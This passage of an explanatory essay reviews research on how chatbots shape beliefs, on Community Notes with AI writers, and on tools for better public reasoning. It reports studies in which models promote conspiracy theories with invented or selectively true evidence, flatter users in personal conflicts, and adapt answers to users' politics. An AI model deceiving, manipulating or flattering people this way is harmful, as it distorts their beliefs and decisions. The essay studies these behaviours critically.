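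This second kind of use weakens the sceptics' argument about attention. A propagandist has to get voters' attention, but the company behind a popular chatbot already has its users' attention. Even chatbots with no instructions to persuade can change opinions. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), 44% of participants said that talking to one had changed their views on American political issues. The changes resembled those in deliberative polls, in which citizens give their opinions before and after discussing an issue with balanced information, so this influence may often be benign.

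Regular users might also stop forming some opinions for themselves. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) describes a person who takes up a belief because an AI system suggested it, acts on it, and keeps relying on it until it supports other beliefs. The account is conceptual, and testing it would require following people through months of ordinary use. Hackenburg's experiments found an effect of 1.9 points after a single conversation, which could matter if people have hundreds of conversations and the effects add up, but nobody yet knows whether they do.

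### Whether truth has an advantage

The 2024 experiment on conspiracy theories that gave MacAskill and Moorhouse hope showed that AI could persuade people of something true. The method also works on new conspiracy theories, before fact-checkers have had much time to respond. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) describes tests in the days after the attempted assassination of Trump in July 2024 and the assassination of Charlie Kirk in September 2025. In both, discussing the conspiracy theories with a chatbot reduced belief in them more than chatting about something else or reading a fact sheet did. There was weaker evidence that participants were also less inclined to believe other conspiracy theories one to two months later.

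If truth has an advantage, chatbots should be worse at instilling conspiracy beliefs than at reducing them. Costello and colleagues tested this with 3,996 Americans. They asked each participant to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned them to a chatbot that argued for or against it. When the researchers removed GPT-4o's safeguards, arguing for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale, and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1. The difference in size could be due to chance. With its safeguards in place, GPT-4o produced similar results and almost never refused to promote the theory.

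On average, then, truth had no built-in advantage, but telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments gave truth one. The chatbot promoting the theories now raised belief by only 4.6 points, while the chatbot arguing against them stayed about as effective as before. In 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, the model failed to do so and often ended up arguing against the theory. In the rest, it still raised belief somewhat by choosing true facts that pointed to a false conclusion, a kind of deception that checking claims one at a time would not catch.

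Among newer models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 all promoted the theories effectively when allowed to invent evidence, and between 41% and 89% of their claims were false. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories it was told to promote, and belief in them fell by 14 points.

Costello and colleagues did find two advantages for truth. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard the case against a theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. The second advantage appeared when participants wrote social media posts and said whether they would share them. After hearing the case against a theory, the share who would post in its favour fell by about 24 percentage points. Hearing the case for it raised that share by at most nine points, and none of the increases was statistically clear. People may be more careful about what they say in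 public than about what they believe, which would slow the spread of falsehoods. But the posts were an exercise, and nobody published them.

Corrections also worked in the first experiment, where participants believed the theory less after a second chatbot rebutted the false claims than they had at the start. But the correction came immediately, and the researchers knew exactly which claims were false. Outside an experiment, someone would have to find out that the conversation had taken place before they could correct the claims.

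### Distrust of accurate material

MacAskill and Moorhouse also worry about the opposite, that people will learn to reject AI even when it is right. Some experiments support this. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) describes earlier research in which AI labels reduced trust in headlines, even true ones, because readers assumed AI had written the whole article. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites 13 experiments, with more than 3,000 participants, in which people trusted work less once they knew AI had contributed to it. In older research on news, readers preferred articles with a human byline to identical ones they thought a computer had written.

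According to the same review, the penalty appears when people know that some of what they are reading comes from AI but can't tell which parts. Much of the internet is like this, so readers may also distrust accurate work by people.

Lower trust does not always mean less influence. Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that labelling a message as AI-generated does not make it less persuasive. Both findings can hold if people rely on trust mainly when they have little else to judge by. Readers have to take a headline on trust, whereas an argument gives them reasons, which may persuade even people who think poorly of the source. If so, AI fakes would damage trust in news reports and recordings more than they would reduce the influence of chatbots.

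People may distrust even a recording for reasons other than suspicion of AI. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) analyses reactions to a fake recording of Sudan's General al-Burhan, in which he seemed to order soldiers to occupy civilians' homes. Most people who commented distrusted it, but only 10.3% of comments mentioned AI. People relied mostly on who had shared it and whether it fitted their politics. These habits helped them reject a fake, but would also lead them to reject a genuine recording that embarrassed their own side.

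Experience with AI may make people harder to persuade. In the conspiracy experiments, participants who trusted AI more changed their minds more in both directions, while frequent users changed theirs less. This correlation doesn't show that frequent use caused the resistance. If frequent use does cause it, it would protect people from misleading chatbots but also make truthful ones less useful.

### Whether competition favours honest models

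MacAskill and Moorhouse expect users to prefer honest AI, while *Thoughts on Epistemic Collapse* predicts that most will choose comfort. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tests these predictions fairly directly, at least for personal advice.

The researchers first measured how often 11 models approved of what a user had done. One set of cases came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on who was at fault. They chose 2,000 posts in which readers had blamed the writer, and on average the models sided with the writer in 51% of them. On a broader set of requests for advice, models approved of the user's actions 47% more often than human advisers did.

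The researchers then asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a more critical version of an AI model. Those who talked to the flattering version were about one point more convinced, on a seven-point scale, that they had been right, and about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. In a second experiment, with 804 people and invented conflicts, the effects on judgement were larger.

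Both conditions behind the competition argument fail here, because users did not prefer the more honest advice and mistook flattery for quality. However, each participant saw only one version, so the experiments do not show which they would have chosen after comparing both. The participants also did not live with the consequences long enough to regret the advice. A manager who loses money by following a flattering adviser might well switch advisers, but someone who loses a friend may never learn that the advice was the cause.

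Developers could make models less sycophantic, as Cheng and colleagues did for their experiment. But training on users' immediate reactions rewards flattery, and so does measuring success by how often people come back. Developers therefore need a measure that doesn't depend on whether the user was pleased. They could, for example, compare a model's verdicts with those of uninvolved people, which Cheng's team did.

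Another test is whether answers change with the user's politics. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) found that only Grok adapted its answers about guns to the politics users had shown when discussing abortion. Such tests need to be repeated often. The February 2026 version of Grok accommodated both liberals and conservatives on abortion, but the version available in July accommodated only conservatives. Outsiders can no longer query the earlier version to find out what changed.

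Newer models have not always been more reliable on plain facts either. In the British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, more than 30% of the claims made by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 were inaccurate. The share was about 13 percentage points lower for GPT-3.5, which was released more than two years earlier. Both models were told to persuade people, so their ordinary answers may be more accurate. Users can at least look up a doubtful fact, but they can't look up a verdict on their own behaviour.

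## Whether AI tools can improve reasoning in time

Fact-checking has advanced the most of the benefits MacAskill and Moorhouse hope for. AI systems now write about half of the community notes that readers of X see.

### How X decides which notes to show

Volunteers propose notes, and other volunteers rate them as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. In the first pilot, in 2021, a note passed if 84% of its ratings were favourable. Organised groups can manipulate a simple count like this, so X's team replaced it. *The Making of Community Notes*, by Baxter, Coleman and colleagues, describes the new algorithm, which uses people's earlier ratings to work out who usually disagrees with whom.

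The algorithm does this by trying to predict the rating that person $u$ will give note $n$:

$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here $\mu$ is the average rating, $i_u$ is how generous this rater usually is, $f_u$ is the rater's viewpoint, and $f_n$ is the note's slant. The algorithm estimates these numbers from past ratings alone, but $f_u$ closely matches raters' political views. If one side likes a note and the other doesn't, the product $f_u f_n$ explains the ratings and $i_n$ stays low. If both sides like it, only a high $i_n$ can explain the ratings, and X shows the note when $i_n$ passes a threshold. The algorithm also holds $i_n$ near zero until a note has enough ratings, in practice at least ten.

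This method measures agreement, not truth. Baxter and colleagues argue that people who usually disagree tend to agree only on accurate notes. An earlier analysis of notes about Covid vaccines provides some support for this, having found 97% of them entirely accurate. But the notes that pass tend to concern plain facts, such as that a video of a bombing is two years old. When the two sides cannot agree on any note, readers see none.

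### What AI writers have added

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* proposed in June 2025 that both people and language models write notes, but only people rate them. X adopted this division of labour and admitted the first AI writer in September 2025. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* covers the first seven months, in which 24 AI accounts wrote 31,464 notes. Readers eventually saw 18.0% of these, compared with 8.9% of the notes people wrote. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of all visible notes, according to Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*.

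X itself runs the largest AI writer. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by the team that runs it, reports that the system wrote 52% of visible notes in June 2026 while using only 22% of the volunteers' ratings. It uses ratings efficiently because it filters out nearly all posts before submitting a note. Over four weeks, the largest stream of posts open to AI writers contained 682,889 posts. The system drafted notes for 76,787 of them and submitted notes for 8,981, and 946 of those posts ended up with a visible note. It also deletes notes that get poor early ratings, sometimes after only three.

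R Street Institute's comparison makes AI writers look better than they are, because X gives them posts that users have already flagged, while people can write about anything. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing 1,614 notes from an AI writer, which the study ran for three months, with 1,332 notes that people wrote on the same posts. X showed readers 18% of the human notes, twice the usual rate, and 13% of the AI notes. Much of the AI writers' apparent advantage therefore seems to come from the posts they are given.

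Raters still liked Li and Bakker's AI notes better than human notes. Politically moderate raters scored them about ten percentage points higher, though the advantage shrank towards both political extremes, fastest on the right. The AI notes had less success because they tended to arrive later and collected a median of 22 ratings, against 51 for human notes. Among people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher, but the difference in how many would have passed was too small to be conclusive. The AI did best on health and conspiracy theories. It had no clear advantage on posts about AI-generated content, where help would be most valuable given MacAskill and Moorhouse's worry about deepfakes. Critical raters also called AI notes unnecessary more often than human notes, since the AI sometimes corrected jokes.

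Combining people and AI in the same note has worked less well so far. In February 2026, X began letting its language model, Grok, draft notes that volunteers then help revise. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter et al., 2026) found that the feedback improved the drafts, especially when it challenged a draft's main claim. Even so, X showed readers a smaller share of these notes than of notes written by people alone or by AI alone, largely because too few volunteers took part. The joint notes did reach posts that other writers had mostly ignored.

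Miller and colleagues describe AI notes as an addition to human ones. The number of notes that became visible each day rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026, and in June 2026, 42% of posts with a visible note had notes only from AI. But the growth figure also suggests that AI notes displaced some human ones. If there were 100 visible notes a day before AI writers arrived, there were 186 a year later. If X's own AI writer kept its 52% share, everyone else, including the other AI writers, produced about 89 of those. People therefore probably had at least a tenth fewer notes shown than before. R Street Institute found no fall in the number of notes people proposed up to March 2026, so AI may be reducing how many human notes are shown more than how many volunteers write.

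### Speed and the effect on sharing

Slowness has long been the system's main weakness. ISD's *The trust consensus paradox* reports a median delay of more than 15 hours between a misleading post and a visible note. During two US hurricanes in 2024, only 10% of the widely shared false claims ISD sampled received a visible note, and the average delay was 46 hours.

AI writers shorten the first part of this delay. On posts where X's AI and someone else both proposed notes, the AI was first 60% of the time. But notes still have to wait for ratings. R Street Institute found that notes that received a verdict waited a median of about six hours for it, whether a person or an AI had written them. Even a note written instantly would usually miss the first hours, when a post gets most of its views. X could avoid this wait by letting AI predict which notes people will find helpful, but then volunteers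 would no longer decide which notes appear initially.

How much good a note does depends largely on how soon it appears. In *Community Notes Moderate Engagement With and Diffusion of False Information Online*, Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) used data from 2023 to estimate that a note cut later reposts by 46.1%. Over the whole life of a post, the reduction was only 11.6%, because much of the sharing had already happened. Being corrected also doesn't seem to make users post misleading content less often. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) compared users whose posts received a visible note with users whose similar posts had proposed notes that never appeared. Both studies used data from before AI began writing notes, and AI-written notes could do more good if they appear sooner.

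### Forecasts and how to score them

Forecasting was supposed to show people which AI systems deserve trust. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened:

$$B=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}(p_j-o_j)^2$$

The outcome $o_j$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, while always answering 50% scores 0.25. Exaggerating your confidence makes your expected score worse. If you believe the probability is $q$ and announce $p$, your expected score is $q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2$, which is lowest when $p=q$.

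Expert forecasters still outperformed language models in March 2025, but several generations of models have appeared since then, so that result is poor evidence about which would do better now. Forethought considers forecasting one of the easier abilities to improve, because events eventually settle every question and developers can train models on the results.

The difficulty is waiting for those results. In an invented example, one system scores 0.10 on average, another scores 0.12, and the gap between them has a standard deviation of 0.2 across questions. The difference would reach two standard errors after about 400 independent questions. An AI system could answer that many in minutes, but people would have to wait months or years to find out which answers were right. Answers to questions about the same upheaval would also tend to be right or wrong together, so the comparison would need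 more than 400 questions.

### Tools that are mostly still sketches

In December 2025, Forethought's *Design Sketches* described five tools to help people work out what to trust. The first would extend community notes to the whole internet. A second would highlight misleading rhetoric as people read or write, including citations that don't support the claim. Reliability tracking would score public figures on whether they got their facts right, made accurate predictions and kept their promises. "Epistemic virtue evals" would test AI systems for bias, flattery and manipulation, for example by switching which side the user seems to favour and checking whether the answer changes. Provenance tracing would let readers follow any claim back to its original evidence.

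Rhetoric highlighting shows how costs could limit such tools. Suppose someone reads 30 pages an hour, with 20 sentences on each, and the tool makes five calls to a language model for every sentence. If each call uses 1,000 tokens (the fragments of words in which developers measure and price text), an hour's reading requires

$$30 \times 20 \times 5 \times 1{,}000 = 3{,}000{,}000 \text{ tokens.}$$

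Forethought estimates that checking an hour of reading would cost between one dollar and hundreds of dollars, depending on the model. At one to ten cents per thousand tokens, roughly its assumption for high-quality models, the cost would be $30 to $300. Few people would pay that to read the news, but each page needs checking only once for all its readers. Checking a page would cost $1 to $10, or at most a tenth of a cent per reader if 10,000 people read it. Publishers and platforms could therefore afford the tool long before individual readers could.

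Community notes are the only one of the five tools used widely, and only on social media. Early versions of rhetoric checking and reliability tracking existed by the end of 2025. Researchers have also built parts of the fourth tool, such as the tests of sycophancy and political accommodation in chatbots, but these are separate studies that users can't easily consult when choosing a model. A full system for tracing provenance is harder to start because it becomes useful only after it covers a great many sources.

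Technical difficulty explains little of this. Forethought is fairly confident that developers could already build several useful tools with existing models, and that nobody has put in the work. People also may not want the results enough to look for them. Community Notes avoided that problem because X put them where people were already reading.

### Questions whose answers nobody can check

MacAskill and Moorhouse's third hope is for AI that reasons well about policy, ethics and long-range strategy. Progress in these areas is hard even to measure. In mathematics, a computer can check every step of a formal proof, so developers can have a model attempt millions of proofs and reward it only for correct ones. The results of a fifty-year strategy would come too late to use in training, and nobody would see what the rejected strategy would have done. In ethics and much of philosophy, people don't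 agree on what would count as checking an answer.

Developers can ask people which answers they prefer and train a model to give similar ones. This improves the model's reasoning if people prefer answers because they are sound. But if raters chose the sounder of two answers 55% of the time and the better-written one 75% of the time, training on their choices would improve the writing much more reliably than the reasoning. A philosophical explanation can feel illuminating without being right, and people who find it satisfying may be especially slow to notice that it is wrong.

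X already trains one of its note-writing models on what volunteers found helpful. The risk is limited because most notes make factual claims and link to a source, and because people with opposing views must approve them. Neither protection would help much with a question such as whether digital minds can suffer, because political opponents could share a mistaken intuition and there would be no source to link to.

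One way to address the shortage of human judgement is to have AI systems grade other AI systems against written criteria. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers have used this method to train models where no automatic check exists. But somebody has to write the criteria, and a grader's errors can pass to every system it trains. Marchal and colleagues hold that trust in an AI source is warranted only if the source is demonstrably competent, shows good habits of reasoning and makes claims that others could prove wrong. The last condition is the most difficult to meet on the hardest questions.

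*Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI advisers with sound judgement might recognise a runaway intelligence explosion as dangerous and warn against it. It also points out that AI developers have a reason to train them not to give such warnings. In a comment, a reader raises a different obstacle, that AI makes up for inefficient learning with enormous amounts of data or feedback, which philosophy and long-range strategy can't supply. AI that learned as much from a few examples as people do might overcome this, but it would also be much more capable in general, and might bring the explosion closer before anyone had the advice.

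### What changes when AI builds the tools

Forethought's 2026 essay *AI for AI for Epistemics* considers what happens once AI does most of the research and programming. Tools for better reasoning used to be limited mainly by the quality of the models, and are now limited by the effort people put into building them. When AI can supply that effort, anyone with enough computing power could build a strong tool quickly. The scarce things would then be computing power, people's trust and some way of telling whether the tool is right.

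This could hurt responsible developers. A good misinformation tracker currently takes editorial judgement and expert knowledge, which Forethought thinks responsible groups tend to have more of, but propagandists can buy computing power as easily as anyone else.

Forethought's first major worry is trust lock-in, in which people keep relying on a tool that doesn't deserve their trust because it became trusted early. Someone with an agenda could build a supposedly neutral fact-checker. More likely, a mediocre tool would become popular before better ones existed and then recommend itself over its rivals. Users who rely on it to judge sources would have little reason to look elsewhere.

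X's system has some of the conditions for this, since one company owns the platform and wrote half of the visible notes. But the company's AI cannot publish a note without approval from volunteers of differing views, which limits the danger. It also uses the same public access as any other AI writer, and its code is open. If X replaced the volunteers with a model that predicted their ratings, it could publish notes faster but would lose the main protection.

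The other worry is that a tool could steer people away from the truth without anyone noticing, including its makers. Developers who optimise a tool hard for something slightly different from truth, such as how helpful its answers seem, could end up with a very powerful tool that is wrong in ways they can't detect. In Forethought's example, such an error could lead a society to hand the universe to digital minds that aren't conscious, or to mistreat ones that are. Competition wouldn't correct the error if rival developers used the same faulty measure.

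### Whether there is time to earn trust

*Beware Epistemic Collapse*, a version of the post that predicts collapse, argues that people whose whole view of the world is falling apart may not trust an AI even if it has never been wrong.

The post's other objection, that there won't be time to build track records, has a partial technical answer. Developers could train a model only on text from before a certain date and then ask it about later events. Because the answers are already known, they could test a forecasting method on thousands of questions in days. The test is valid only if no later information has leaked into the training text. A method that forecasts an ordinary decade well might also still fail in a decade that contained a century of change.

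There is no such shortcut for building institutions. AI writers went from their first notes to half of all visible notes in about eight months, but the system that judged those notes had taken more than four years to develop. In that time, its designers tried several algorithms, attracted volunteers and learned that the volunteers preferred to work anonymously. The best argument for starting early is that this system was already in place when capable AI arrived, so there was somewhere to use the AI and a way for people to reject its work.

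Starting early could also cause trust lock-in if the early tool is bad. Forethought replies that some tool will get the advantage of being first anyway, and that people who worry about lock-in shouldn't leave that position to others. This reply is persuasive only if outsiders can inspect the tool. X publishes its code, notes and ratings, which made most of the research on AI-written notes possible. But when R Street Institute did its analysis, X had not disclosed who ran the AI accounts. Meta, TikTok and YouTube have launched similar systems based on X's algorithm. *Beyond Community Notes* (Lloyd, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found that none of them publishes the code or data that would let outsiders check its system.

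Part of the preparation is collecting information that later AI won't be able to produce any faster. Forethought suggests recording how researchers discuss their work and gathering many examples of decisions people consider wise. Small organisations that can't afford to build the best tools could publish tests of other developers' tools, which would cost less and give the large developers a reason to improve.

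*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also proposes AI tutors to keep politicians informed, and model specifications that discourage flattery. Because a series of modest advances might never cause alarm, it suggests agreeing in advance on an event that marks the start of the explosion, such as AI doing half the work of machine learning researchers. Another proposal is to slow the explosion, for example by requiring safety tests before release. That would give people more time to come to trust each tool, but MacAskill and Moorhouse think it would probably require an international agreement, because otherwise countries that ignored the rules would gain an advantage.

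One proposal that doesn't depend on better technology is to let civil servants who handle sensitive matters use the best models. Governments can do this by relaxing their purchasing rules, signing confidentiality agreements with AI companies and starting to train staff. If officials also record the advice they receive and how it turned out, early use lets them learn when a model tends to be wrong before they need it in a crisis. Their own records would help because public forecasting records don't measure how well a model understands a ministry's programmes.
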